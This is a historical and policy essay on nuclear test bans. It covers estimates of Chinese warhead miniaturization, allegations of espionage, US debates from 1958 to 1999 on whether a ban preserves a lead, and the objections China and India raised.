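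If efficiency here means yield-to-weight ratio, the ratings imply about 2.5 kilotons per kilogram for the W88 and 1.1 for the W76. Public sources usually give their yields as 475 and 100 kilotons, so Zhang would be assuming weights of roughly 190 and 90 kilograms. On these numbers, the 535 is about 20 kilograms heavier and 50 kilotons less powerful than the W88, while the 5×5 is slightly heavier and slightly less powerful than the W76. The ratings depend as much on the weights assumed for the American warheads as on those assumed for the Chinese ones.

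Earlier Western estimates rated Chinese warhead design much lower. In 2004 Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist on Chinese nuclear forces, estimated that the warheads China had developed by about 1990 weighed roughly 500 kilograms, with yields of hundreds of kilotons. Schneider calls this a substantial underestimate of Chinese progress. Some of the difference may arise because the two weight estimates include different components. A warhead inside its re-entry vehicle, the shell that protects it during descent, weighs considerably more than the nuclear device alone.

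A missile can carry more warheads if each one weighs less. If a missile has 1,000 kilograms available for warheads, it can carry two of 500 kilograms or ten of 95. The real numbers would be lower because each warhead also needs a shell and the missile needs equipment to release them. But if Zhang is right, China finished its last tests with far more options for putting several warheads on one missile than the older estimates implied.

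Some independent evidence supports the general claim, though it cannot confirm a weight of 95 kilograms or an efficiency of 90 per cent. Schneider cites declassified CIA reports indicating that several of China's tests in the 1990s were used to develop new warheads for long-range missiles. He also quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2023 that a version of the DF-31 can reach the continental United States with several independently aimed warheads. A missile of that size needs light warheads to do this.

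Schneider also cites a second set of numbers, which is weaker evidence. He presents it as a 2017 disclosure by the Chinese missile force, but he cites a thread on an internet forum. According to this list, the DF-41 can carry one warhead of 1,600 kilograms and 5.5 megatons, six of 250 kilograms and 650 kilotons, or ten of 165 kilograms and 150 kilotons. Schneider suggests that the smallest could be a modified 5×5. That would make it 70 kilograms heavier than the 5×5, with a slightly lower yield for its weight, which is possible but hardly confirms Zhang's figures.

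Schneider writes that Zhang claims unique access to Chinese information and test data. Zhao and the book's summary describe a history drawn from open Chinese-language sources, including memoirs and blogs for the hydrogen bomb. Such sources can be good on who did what and when, but exact weights and yields are harder to verify because China keeps the official data secret.

The sequence of tests is perhaps more informative than the exact figures. By the end of 1992, China had conducted 38 tests by the usual count. It then needed fewer than ten more to get from the 535 to the 5×5, and these also served other purposes. One took place on 7 October 1994, when Hecker and four colleagues from Los Alamos were visiting the Chinese weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics. Their hosts told them that China wanted a few more tests before the ban to improve safety, but did not mention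 that one was happening that week. In Zhang's account, as Hecker reports it, this test demonstrated the key principles of a lighter second generation of warheads. The Chinese designer Xue Bencheng later called one of the 1996 tests "a great spanning leap" towards miniaturization.

So if the figures are roughly right, a country that had already conducted about 40 tests could apparently develop another advanced design with fewer than ten more. The figures also suggest that the United States gained little yield for a given weight from its additional tests. It had conducted more than 20 times as many, but was ahead by only about a quarter on one warhead and a tenth on the other.

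### How much did espionage help?

If China also benefited from American tests, those designs depended on more tests than the Chinese total. In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88 and some information on six other American warheads. A U.S. House committee under Christopher Cox, which had been investigating exports of missile and space technology, added the nuclear laboratories to its inquiry in October 1998.

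The public version of the Cox report, released in May 1999, stated that China had stolen classified information on every American long-range missile warhead then deployed. As Schneider quotes it, the report named the W76 and the W88 and added that China might also have acquired American weapons codes. The Wisconsin Project's *China's Nuclear Update 1999* (1999) summarises the Cox committee's allegation that China stole W88 design information from Los Alamos in the mid-1980s.

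By then the affair had become a scandal. On 6 March *The New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. In September 2000 the newspaper admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards. Hecker writes that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

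This does not settle whether China obtained the secrets elsewhere. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reviewed the damage for the Director of Central Intelligence in April 1999, concluded that China had obtained classified American warhead information through espionage, including at least basic design information on the W88. According to Hecker's summary, the panel thought this had probably sped up Chinese development by helping designers focus on the most promising approaches. It judged that China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads. Stanford University scholars who reviewed the Cox report found factual errors and unwarranted conclusions in it.

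Zhang largely denies that espionage brought significant benefits. Schneider disagrees and suggests that the 535 could be a Chinese version of the W88 and the 5×5 a version of the W76, at least in their second stage, adapted to Chinese needs. He infers this from their similar performance and from the Cox report's list. But similar performance is weak evidence of copying, because designers who want many warheads on a missile face the same physics and similar weight limits, and could reach similar results independently.

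Zhang's denial is also open to doubt, because Chinese weapons scientists had personal reasons to reject the accusation. Hecker's Chinese colleagues told him that many people in China believed the Cox report, and that the pioneers of the programme were hurt when even friends and relatives seemed to believe it. The government responded by giving them public honours and medals. Scientists in this position are unlikely to admit in their memoirs that foreign secrets helped, even if they did.

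Hecker has his own stake in the question, since he directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and had worked for years on the scientific cooperation with China that the Cox report ended. He believes that Chinese visitors were more interested in how American laboratories did science than in particular weapons. But he accepts the Jeremiah panel's view rather than Zhang's near-total denial, and adds that public information cannot show how much the Chinese programme gained. He also mentions possible help from Russia, whose weapons institutes began scientific cooperation with China's in 1992, although little is known about what China learned from it.

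The panel's conclusion seems the most plausible because it is the only one of these judgements based on a review of the classified evidence, and it fits the tests that followed. If China had been able to build a working copy from stolen information, it would have had less reason to keep testing until July 1996, which did it some diplomatic harm. A description of a successful warhead can save many tests by showing which approach works, but China still needed to test its own devices to learn whether its factories could make a reliable version.

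To the extent that espionage helped, 46 tests are fewer than a country working alone would have needed, and the large American record was worth more than it appears from the totals. But a rival could then also get some of the benefit of that record without repeating the tests, which complicates the American claim.

### What yield-to-weight leaves out

Yield-to-weight ratio is a poor measure of how advanced a warhead is, because large warheads generally have better ratios than small ones. China's 5×5 is a newer design than its 535 but has half the ratio. The largest warhead on the forum list would have a higher ratio than either, at 3.4 kilotons per kilogram, but a single 1,600-kilogram warhead would not be considered the most modern option. Zhang's comparisons are reasonable only because each is between warheads of roughly the same size.

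Making a warhead safer can add weight without adding yield. Under the American one-point safety rule, if the chemical explosive goes off by accident at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. After talks with Chinese scientists in 1994, Hecker and his colleagues concluded that China had built its warheads mainly to be reliable, apparently without designing them to meet this standard. China relied on strict handling procedures to prevent accidents. Schneider notes that Chinese designers have more design options because they don't have to follow the American rule.

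The Chinese warheads of that time apparently also lacked insensitive high explosive, which is safer but delivers less energy for its weight. China claimed to have demonstrated its use in a nuclear device only in its last test, on 29 July 1996. A warhead may have an impressive ratio partly because it lacks protections that another country insists on. The 80 and 90 per cent ratings do not account for this.

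The ratio also excludes protection against unauthorised use. When Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited the Chinese test site in the early 1980s, he was asked for help with permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent such use. The US government refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Hecker's team thought that by 1994 China might have obtained the technology from Russia. These locks can be developed largely without nuclear tests, so a country's progress on them depends little on how many tests it has conducted.

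The ratio also doesn't measure how sure a state can be that its warhead will work. A warhead that yields 95 kilotons in one test may still perform poorly when it is cold, old or slightly different from the tested device. American designers had enough tests to check such variations. A country that develops an advanced design in fewer than ten tests can check few of them, so it may know that the design works but not how close it is to failing.

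Hecker thinks this shortage still limits China. He writes that American tests also used much better instruments, so the gap in data is wider than the gap in the number of tests. He expects China to find it difficult, if not impossible, to field warheads much more sophisticated than those it tested in the 1990s. Russia may be freer to do so because the Soviet Union tested 715 times. Schneider, by contrast, attributes further Chinese improvements to secret tests since 1996, which China denies conducting.

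Hecker's judgement carries weight because he ran an American weapons laboratory and has visited the Chinese one, although he offers no test data to support it. If he is right, China can build modern warheads, but its short test record limits how far it can move beyond its current designs. That limit may matter little as long as the 535 and the 5×5 meet China's needs.

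## Who in the United States argued that a test ban would preserve a lead?

Hecker believes that China's short test record limits what it can build. If he is right, a ban that keeps the record short helps the United States. American officials first made this argument about the Soviet Union in 1958, and officials made it again in 1963 and in the 1990s. Each time, other officials with access to the same secrets rejected it.

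### 1958: the Bethe panel

In April 1958 Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Eisenhower that the Soviet Union was stopping its tests as of 31 March, and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. Eisenhower replied that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests "of unprecedented intensity", according to the *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States, the State Department's published diplomatic record. Eisenhower's advisers who favoured a halt likewise wanted it to start only after Hardtack, a large series of tests that the United States was about to begin.

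In January 1958 the National Security Council had asked for a study of what each side would lose from a test ban. Hans Bethe, a physicist at Cornell University, led a panel with members from the weapons laboratories, the armed forces, the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American weapons programme. The panel's findings appear in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group* (1958). The panel expected that by the end of the year the United States would have tested designs for warheads weighing from 100 to 20,000 pounds, and would be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly all weight classes. Its figures for American yields were much more reliable than its Soviet ones, because most of them came from measurements. The panel had to infer Soviet yields from the sound waves of distant explosions and then guess how much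 they would improve by December.

The panel expected continued testing to erase the lead. A warhead of any given weight has a practical limit on its yield, and the United States was already close to that limit for heavy warheads. The Soviets had more room to improve and would probably do so faster. If both sides kept testing, they would end up with similar warheads and differ mainly in when they developed them.

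To illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers, suppose the best possible warhead scores 100, American warheads score 90 and Soviet ones 60. Each year of testing closes a fifth of a country's remaining distance to 100. During a halt, American warheads stay the same, while espionage and laboratory work close a twentieth of the Soviet gap each year.

| | At the start | After five years of testing | After a five-year halt |
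|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90 | 97 | 90 |
| Soviet Union | 60 | 87 | 67 |
| American lead | 30 | 10 | 23 |

The halt leaves the United States with more than twice the lead but worse warheads than it could have had. The panel did not agree on whether a halt would bring a net military advantage, because it had not had time to study the effects on whole weapons systems.

In April, the Science Advisory Committee under James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, discussed the panel's findings in Puerto Rico. It concluded that a halt after Hardtack would leave the United States technically superior for at least several years, whereas continued testing would not. Killian's office made a stronger case in a paper that Keeny forwarded in the summer of 1958 with *Memorandum From Keeny to Goodpaster*. The office argued that more tests would improve American weapons but not their position relative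 to Soviet ones, and might worsen it. It added that an earlier halt would have left the United States with a much larger advantage.

### Why the Pentagon disagreed in 1958

Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, accepted the estimates of who was ahead. In *Memorandum From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Quarles) to the Chairman*, Quarles (1958) told Bethe that the gap would narrow with or without testing, but more slowly without it. The pace without testing would depend on things the United States could hardly control, and he named espionage, secret tests, Soviet ingenuity in finding partial substitutes for testing, and Soviet willingness to accept warheads less certain to perform as designed. In the table's terms, Quarles agreed that a halt would preserve more of the lead, but he doubted that anyone could know how much.

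He also doubted that a lead in warheads was the right thing to preserve, because the Soviets could make up for a heavier warhead with a bigger rocket, better accuracy or more missiles. Bethe's panel had noted that the two countries had different needs. An American missile needed a range of 1,500 miles to do what a Soviet one could do with about 1,000, and an American submarine missile needed twice the range of a Soviet one to reach its targets. The panel thought Soviet warheads would probably meet most of the Soviet Union's major military needs by the end of 1958, while the United States still wanted much better light warheads. The United States therefore had more reason to keep testing, even though it was ahead.

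The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, disliked the argument about relative position. Writing for them in *Memorandum From Twining to McElroy*, Twining (1958) called it "fallacious to assume" that present superiority would last, and thought that officials had perhaps paid too much attention to parity and superiority. The chiefs wanted particular weapons, including missile defence warheads and small battlefield weapons, which they could not get under a halt however far behind the Soviets were. In a second *Memorandum From Twining to McElroy*, in August, they warned that a suspension would in practice be permanent, because world opinion would make it very difficult to resume testing even if the United States believed the Soviets were cheating.

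Bethe's panel also worried about what a permanent halt would do to the laboratories. Scientists who expected testing to resume might use the time to accumulate new ideas. If they thought testing had ended for good, the weapons groups would "certainly deteriorate rapidly". A country that keeps its test data but loses the people who understand them could lose some of its lead even if its rival learns nothing.

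The argument about the lead probably did not decide the matter. *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (Dulles, 1958) records a meeting on 26 April between Dulles, the secretary of state, and Killian, Quarles and others. Dulles asked whether refining nuclear weapons was worth moral isolation, and warned that the United States might lose Japan, Germany and Britain as allies. He suggested suspending tests for 12, 18 or 24 months and resuming if no inspection system was working by then. The scientists' conclusion helped him because it meant the United States could suspend tests without obvious military harm. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought there would be harm, because the Soviets would already have proven warheads of up to four megatons and missiles to deliver them.

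The moratorium began that October and ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. During it, Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defence, set out the view in *Letter From Secretary of Defense McNamara to the President’s Adviser on Disarmament* that a continued halt would hamper both countries but give the Soviets two advantages. They could learn American secrets more easily than Americans could learn theirs, and they were less likely to refrain from experiments close to the line between laboratory work and testing. McNamara would soon argue for a test ban.

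Burr and Montford (2003), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the period, attribute the end of the moratorium to pressure for testing on both sides. But the Soviets chose when it ended, and they were well prepared. In the 1963 *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, the chiefs counted 34 large-yield devices in the latest Soviet series alone. They also thought that the Soviets had learned more about the effects of high-altitude explosions. After a halt of less than three years, the Soviets led in at least two areas.

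### 1963: McNamara's case for a partial ban

By 1959, new data had made Killian less confident that a monitoring network could detect underground tests, so in *Memorandum From Killian to Eisenhower* that year he had already suggested the smaller step of banning tests in the atmosphere first. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 did roughly this.

McNamara defended the treaty before the Senate on 13 August. According to *Highlights of Secretary McNamara’s Senate Testimony Today*, he called American nuclear forces "manifestly superior" and assured the senators that the treaty would help maintain this superiority. His claim covered missile numbers as well as warhead design. The United States had more than 500 missiles and expected to have 1,700 by 1966, while the Soviet Union had only a fraction as many. On warhead design, he claimed better yield-to-weight ratios only for small and intermediate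 weapons.

The Soviet Union had the advantage in very large weapons. *Moscow Test Ban Treaty*, a page on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, quotes the Joint Chiefs' testimony of 15 August that the Soviets were ahead in weapons of tens of megatons, in their yield-to-weight ratios and in knowledge of their effects. It also cites McNamara's testimony that one device from the 1961 Soviet test series could become a 100-megaton weapon. The page uses McNamara's own reasoning against him, arguing that if a test ban preserves a lead, this one preserved the Soviet lead in the largest weapons.

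McNamara answered that very large warheads were not worth having. The huge missiles needed to carry them were expensive and difficult to protect against a surprise attack. Better accuracy was also a cheaper way to destroy a target. Time's *Defense*, a report on his testimony, gives the Pentagon's rule that a 20 per cent improvement in accuracy is equivalent to doubling a warhead's yield. This agrees with a formula that analysts commonly use for attacks on hardened targets such as missile silos:

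destructive power = Y^(2/3) / d²

Here Y is the yield and d is the typical distance by which the missile misses. Doubling Y multiplies the result by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. Reducing d by 20 per cent multiplies the result by 1/0.8², or about 1.56. Engineers can improve accuracy without nuclear tests, so a country behind in yield has another way to catch up. Quarles had made the same point about the Soviets in 1958, as a reason not to rely on an American lead.

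McNamara also told the senators that if the Soviets broke the treaty, they could not achieve a significant or permanent strategic lead in a single series of tests. This assurance weakened the claim that the treaty protected something valuable, because if the Soviets could gain so little from a carefully planned series, preventing one did not preserve much of an American lead.

### Who objected in 1963

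Edward Teller, one of the developers of the hydrogen bomb, told the Senate that signing the treaty had been a mistake and that ratifying it would be a much greater one. Time reported that his main concern was that the United States would be unable to perfect a defence against missiles. Past Daily's *Dr. Edward Teller*, a short introduction to a recording of his 1 September broadcast, adds that he thought the Soviets were ahead in missile defence and pointed to their atmospheric tests. So he feared that the treaty would preserve Soviet gains, but he was apparently more worried about missile defence than about very large bombs.

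General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force told senators that he would probably have opposed the treaty if the government had not already agreed to it. One of his reasons was that the United States had not developed a bomb of 50 to 100 megatons. General Thomas Power, who commanded the country's bombers and long-range missiles, doubted that the United States could or would maintain its superiority under the treaty.

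Senator John Stennis, whose subcommittee had held hearings on a test ban since September 1962, asked whether the United States needed atmospheric tests to develop missile defences, penetrate Soviet ones and make sure its own missiles would survive a surprise attack. By 6 September 1963 he had decided that the military disadvantages were too serious and that he would vote no, according to the Congressional Record's *Interim Report on Military and Technical Implications of the Partial Test Ban* (1963). Comparing warheads by yield-to-weight ratio does not settle these questions, because a country can have excellent warheads and still not know how its missiles, radars and communications would behave near an explosion.

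The weapons scientists were divided too. The Federation of American Scientists, which supported the treaty, listed John Foster, the director of Livermore, among the main opposing witnesses. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, supported the treaty. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research, disagreed with Teller. Brown had earlier sat on Bethe's panel and then directed Livermore. These men knew most of the same test results, so they probably disagreed less about the data than about which future weapons would matter.

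In July the Joint Chiefs had drawn up conditions for accepting a partial ban. One, in the *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16*, was that the Soviet Union must not have a militarily significant advantage in nuclear technology when the treaty was ratified. A month later they testified that it was ahead in the largest weapons, but accepted the treaty anyway. They judged the disadvantages tolerable and received four assurances, which the Democrat and Chronicle (1963), a newspaper in Rochester, New York, summarised:

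1. The United States would continue developing weapons through "aggressive" underground testing.
2. It would maintain modern laboratories and be ready to resume atmospheric tests if the Soviets broke the treaty.
3. It would continue building up its forces.
4. It would improve its ability to detect cheating.

The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 in September 1963. During the debate, one senator recalled the government's promise to maintain American superiority through intensive underground testing, according to the Congressional Record's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The administration was therefore claiming that a ban would preserve the lead while also promising more tests to maintain it.

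The United States kept its promise to continue testing. By Hecker's count, it carried out nearly 400 tests in the ten years after the treaty, while the Soviet Union carried out about 170. The American record grew by over 200 tests more than the Soviet one because the treaty allowed both countries to continue testing and the United States tested more. The treaty mainly stopped them from learning about very large explosions and explosions at high altitude. The Soviets were ahead in both areas, so if the treaty froze anyone's lead, it froze the Soviet one. That lead seems to have mattered little, because the United States continued to rely on smaller and more accurate weapons.

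### 1995: zero yield and its safeguards

The Clinton administration was seeking a ban that would end underground testing as well. When Clinton announced in July 1993 that the United States would not conduct further tests, he accepted that more tests could bring some improvements in safety and reliability. But he argued that they would also ensure that other nations resumed testing, and that the harm from this would outweigh the improvements.

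The laboratories wanted funding in return for supporting a ban. Von Hippel remembers Al Narath, the director of Sandia, telling Hazel O'Leary in effect that the laboratories could agree with her if they received as much money for not testing as for testing. Later that year, von Hippel found a White House official enforcing a minimum budget of $3.6 billion a year for the Energy Department's weapons programme, which the laboratories were largely free to spend as they chose. Each of the three laboratory directors named the investments he would need to support a ban.

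Negotiators still had to decide whether the treaty would allow very-low-yield tests, which reach a chain reaction but release far less energy than a weapon. Some officials in the Pentagon and the laboratories wanted to keep them. On 11 August 1995 Clinton announced that the United States would seek a zero-yield treaty, which would forbid even the smallest. He attached six safeguards:

1. A stockpile stewardship programme would maintain confidence in existing warheads.
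2. The government would maintain modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists.
3. It would keep the ability to resume testing.
4. It would improve its monitoring of the treaty.
5. It would gather intelligence on other countries' nuclear programmes.
6. If the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify a warhead type that was critical to deterrence, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty, in consultation with Congress.

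Several of these safeguards resemble the assurances of 1963, but stewardship has replaced aggressive underground testing at the top of the list. The government was now promising to keep its lead without further nuclear tests, and whether it could do so depended on a stewardship programme that was only just beginning. The sixth safeguard allowed for the programme's possible failure, although Twining had doubted in 1958 that any escape clause would be usable in practice.

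### 1999: the Senate debate

The administration told the Senate that a test ban would preserve the American lead, because the United States had conducted more tests than any other country. The United States had not tested since 1992 and saw no need to resume, so it would give up little by ratifying the treaty. The treaty would make it harder for other countries to add to their much shorter test records.

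Opponents led by Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona believed, as von Hippel describes their view, that American security would suffer because the United States would obey the treaty and other countries would not. Their argument does not depend on distrusting every foreign government, because no monitoring system can detect an arbitrarily small explosion. Under a zero-yield treaty, a country could always conduct some forbidden tests without much risk of discovery.

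Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia, linked this to the problem of ageing warheads in testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee that October. He warned that the United States would be at an "intolerable disadvantage" if it kept strictly to zero yield while other countries experimented up to the limit of detection. His warning is the best answer to the claim that a ban preserves a lead, because it applies even if the United States starts with one.

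In the earlier example of margin and uncertainty, both countries had a margin of 3, but the country with the test record had an uncertainty of 1.5 and the other had 4. Suppose the first country's uncertainty rises to 2.5 as its warheads age and engineers replace their parts, while small secret tests reduce the other country's to 2.5. The ratio of margin to uncertainty falls from 2 to 1.2 in the first country and rises from 0.75 to 1.2 in the second. The first country has lost its advantage even though it still has all its old data.

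How realistic this is depends on how fast uncertainty grows as warheads age and how much a country can learn from tests small enough to hide. The senators knew neither in 1999, when stewardship had not been running long enough to show whether it could limit the growth in uncertainty. Von Hippel reports that after the vote, the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the benefits of a treaty in limiting new weapons far outweighed any advances from very small secret tests. The opponents' case was therefore stronger when they made it than it was a few years later.

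Robinson's warning also has a weakness as an argument against ratification. The United States was already observing zero yield without the treaty, and has continued to. Rejecting the treaty neither gave American scientists any tests nor removed the chance that others would secretly conduct small ones. It did delay the right to demand inspections. The asymmetry Robinson described was a reason to end the moratorium or insist on a treaty with a higher yield limit, but few senators were proposing to resume testing.

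Politics also shaped the result. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist who advised the government on nuclear weapons, had advised O'Leary in 1993 to allow the final tests because the treaty would later need the laboratory directors' support. Robinson's testimony suggests that Drell was right to worry. Before the debate began, Kyl had collected promises to vote against the treaty, and the majority leader, Trent Lott, kept the hearings and debate short. Fifty of the 54 Republicans voted no, as did one independent.

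The next day Clinton predicted "a lot of testing" if the president and the Senate ever both opposed the treaty, according to the Acronym Institute's *Senate rejection of Test Ban*. His successor, George W. Bush, opposed ratification, but the United States did not resume testing.

### When a halt can preserve a lead

The 1958 moratorium was too short to show whether a halt can preserve a lead for long, and the 1963 treaty did not stop testing. Only the halt that followed the Cold War has lasted long enough to be a real trial. It also comes closest to the conditions earlier advocates assumed, because it covers tests of every size in every environment and the main nuclear powers all say they observe it.

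Even under those conditions, the lead lasts only if the country behind still wants what it has not tested and cannot get it another way. China and India objected that a ban would hold them back. But the "partial substitutes for testing" that worried Quarles in 1958 have improved greatly, and a longer halt gives a rival more time to develop them.

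## Why did China and India say the ban would hold them down?

Bethe's panel argued in 1958 that a halt to testing favours the country whose designs are already close to the practical limit. In 1986 Chinese designers used similar reasoning to conclude that a test ban could leave them behind. India, which had campaigned for a ban for decades, turned against the test ban treaty in 1996 for partly different reasons.

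### The warning of 1986

By the end of 1984 China had conducted 32 tests. The last showed that the principles behind a smaller warhead worked, but the designers had not yet turned them into a finished weapon. China then went 30 months without testing. Ray (2015), in *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"*, a study of the Chinese neutron bomb, notes that the pause coincided with Gorbachev's moratorium and the retirement of the weapons programme's most powerful patrons. Gorbachev was urging Reagan to sign a test ban, and the Chinese scientists feared that Reagan would agree.

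Deng Jiaxian, who had led the theoretical work on China's first atomic bomb, was dying of cancer when he called two colleagues, Yu Min and Hu Side, to his hospital bed. Together they wrote a report to the Communist Party's Central Committee. According to Ray, they warned that the other nuclear powers could soon no longer need to test, and that political pressure for a ban could then grow. They argued that China had to test faster and finish a miniaturised warhead before that happened. The scientists bypassed the bureaucracy and used personal contacts to get the report to Deng Xiaoping, China's leader. The Central Committee approved it and provided the money.

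The scientists were thus claiming that the United States and the Soviet Union had progressed far enough that they could soon stop testing without losing much. This forecast was premature. Reagan did not agree to a ban, and the American laboratories were still asking for more tests in 1993. But the scientists were right that a ban was coming and that China had limited time.

Both available accounts summarise the proposal instead of quoting it, and hindsight may have shaped both. Ray relies largely on biographies of the scientists published from 2000 onwards, after the ban and after the Cox report had accused China of theft. Beijing Institute of Technology's *邓稼先* (2023), a reprint of a commemorative newspaper article, names only Deng and Yu as the proposal's authors and gives its title as a proposal for China's nuclear weapons development plan. The article credits them with bringing China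 to the level of laboratory simulation before the ban. It reports that Deng's last words were a plea not to let others leave China too far behind.

The approval did not immediately lead to a rush of tests. China conducted six tests from 1985 to the end of 1992, or one every 16 months, and then seven between October 1993 and July 1996, or one every five months. Medalia (1997), in *Chinese Nuclear Testing and Warhead Development*, a study for the US Congress, notes that even this faster pace was within the programme's historical range.

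China also changed the kind of tests it ran. Medalia finds that most tests below about 100 kilotons had yields of 10 kilotons or less between 1972 and 1992, but well above 20 kilotons after that. China also moved most of its testing from mountain tunnels to vertical shafts, which the United States used mainly for weapons development. Only two of the nine tests Medalia plots for the 1990s were in the tunnel area. He concludes that the shaft tests of the 1990s were very probably for designing weapons. This fits the strategy the scientists had proposed in 1986.

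### The charge that a ban would freeze the gap

In June 1993, Hu Side, deputy director of the Chinese weapons laboratory, hosted six American specialists and about 25 Chinese experts in Beijing for talks on a test ban. *The Comprehensive Test Ban*, the American delegation's report, published by the Natural Resources Defense Council, notes that Hu wanted the discussion kept out of the newspapers. The participants may therefore have spoken more frankly than diplomats did.

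Chen Xueyin argued that no country should use a ban to limit others while preserving its own superiority. He meant superiority in the size of arsenals as much as in test data. Even after the reductions planned for 2003, he said, the United States and Russia would each have about ten times as many nuclear weapons as Britain, France or China, and a ban would only freeze this imbalance.

Other participants objected to the timetable. The American laboratories wanted 15 more tests before the end of September 1996, about 40 per cent of the number China had ever conducted. Li Bin said that other countries might have their own reasons for testing, and that the United States should not set the deadline alone. Another Chinese participant asked whether a quota of perhaps 20 tests would be more reasonable than a deadline. Twenty more tests each could have increased China's total by more than half and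 the American total by about 2 per cent.

Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that works on arms control, heard a blunter version at the same Beijing institute in 2002. In *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests* (2025), he recalls an impassioned talk by a scientist who had played a key role in China's testing programme. The scientist argued to his colleagues that the two nuclear superpowers had pursued the treaty to lock in their significant advantage over China, not out of moral or environmental concern.

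Kulacki published this account 23 years later and does not name the speaker. It is still useful evidence of what people in the Chinese programme believed, because the scientist was speaking mainly to colleagues, six years after China had signed the treaty. It is much weaker evidence of what the superpowers intended. American officials told the Senate in 1999 that the treaty would preserve the American lead, but they were trying to win over senators who cared about military strength. Richard Garwin, one of the American visitors in 1993, had told the Chinese that the main purpose of a ban was now to stop nuclear weapons spreading.

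The Americans also presented a ban as an advantage for China. Christopher Paine, who edited the delegation's report, told his hosts that a ban could suppress India's nuclear potential, presumably to China's benefit. China had conducted 38 tests at the time and India one, so a ban would have left China with the longer test record.

### What China asked for in the negotiations

Formal negotiations began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. China took part while it continued testing. That October, a senior Foreign Ministry official told reporters in Beijing that China planned "a few more" tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Plans ‘a Few More’ Nuclear Tests*. He said the tests would show that China could do it, so that nobody would try to blackmail it with nuclear threats. He also said that China had decided to stop once the treaty was signed. Other officials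 argued that China needed tests to close a technological gap with the other nuclear powers.

William Perry, the US secretary of defence, had just visited Beijing and suggested that China replace its tests with computer simulation. He offered to discuss exchanging information as far as American security allowed. The Chinese Foreign Ministry official was interested but thought the idea might be easier technically than politically, because countries without nuclear weapons could regard it as another form of proliferation.

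Chinese scientists had asked about this in 1993. Paine answered that simulation combined with data from past tests would be enough to maintain existing American weapons, and that the dispute was over how far it could help design new ones. Perry's suggestion was less attractive to China than it may have sounded, because American programs could not supply the missing results from tests of Chinese warheads.

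In Geneva, China also demanded an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those for mining or excavation. The United States had already tested such uses and given them up. Other governments objected that a civilian explosion could also provide data for weapons, and that inspectors would have trouble telling it from a weapons test. Such an exception would have let China add to its test record. It is unclear whether China intended this, since it may have wanted the option for its economy or as something to trade away later.

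In June 1996 China accepted a ban on these explosions too. In return, the treaty allows a review conference to consider permitting them, ten years after the treaty takes effect. The conference would have to agree by consensus, so any party could block permission.

China also wanted the nuclear powers to promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The official in Beijing called American opposition to this the biggest obstacle to the treaty. The Chinese scientists had said in 1993 that a no-first-use promise mattered more than testing. The final treaty doesn't contain one.

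China gave up two of its main demands but kept testing until the treaty text was nearly complete. Its last test was on 29 July 1996. China announced a moratorium starting the next day and signed the treaty as soon as it opened for signature. This suggests that the government cared more about having time to finish its test programme than about either demand.

### India's objection

India had wanted a test ban for longer than almost any other country. Its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a halt to nuclear testing in 1954. In August 1986, India's ambassador joined those of Argentina, Greece, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania in asking the United Nations to circulate a joint text under agenda items that included an urgent end to nuclear tests (United Nations, *Письмо постоянных представителей Аргентины, Греции, Индии, Мексики, Объединенной Республики Танзании и Швеции*, 1986).

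Ten years later India refused to sign. Arundhati Ghose, its ambassador in Geneva, told the conference in June 1996 that the treaty would ban explosions but allow other weapons research, so the nuclear powers could keep improving their weapons with computers and laboratory experiments. India also objected that these powers had not committed to disarm by any date, and that the treaty could not enter into force without Indian ratification, which it saw as an attempt to pressure it into joining.

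The conference worked by consensus, which let India block the treaty there in August. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. Only Bhutan and Libya joined India in voting against it.

The objection about laboratory work is that it can improve weapons without a nuclear explosion, and that countries with long test records can get more from it than others can. The treaty would be unfair to India in particular only if the second claim is true. India had conducted one test, of a fission device in 1974. It could legally have built the same computers and lasers as the United States, but it would have had almost no test data of its own to check the results against.

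The second part is fairly strong, because data from old tests helps in checking a weapons code. The first is more doubtful. Chen had told the Americans in 1993 that a ban should in principle cover research on laser fusion, but could not in practice because the research also had civilian uses. He thought scientists would still need nuclear tests to turn its results into weapons. If he was right, the permitted research could help keep old warheads working but could not easily produce very different ones.

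Later American plans partly support both Chen and India. The plan to certify the W87-1 without a nuclear test is the kind of progress Ghose complained about. But if Miller is right that current designs stay within the range already tested, these plans do not show that laboratory work can replace tests for a radically new weapon.

India's argument also doesn't explain the country's decisions very well. If the treaty's only flaw had been weakness, India could have signed it and kept demanding a stronger one. Signing would have meant giving up the right to test, which India evidently wanted to keep. It had conducted far fewer tests than China, with which it had fought a border war in 1962.

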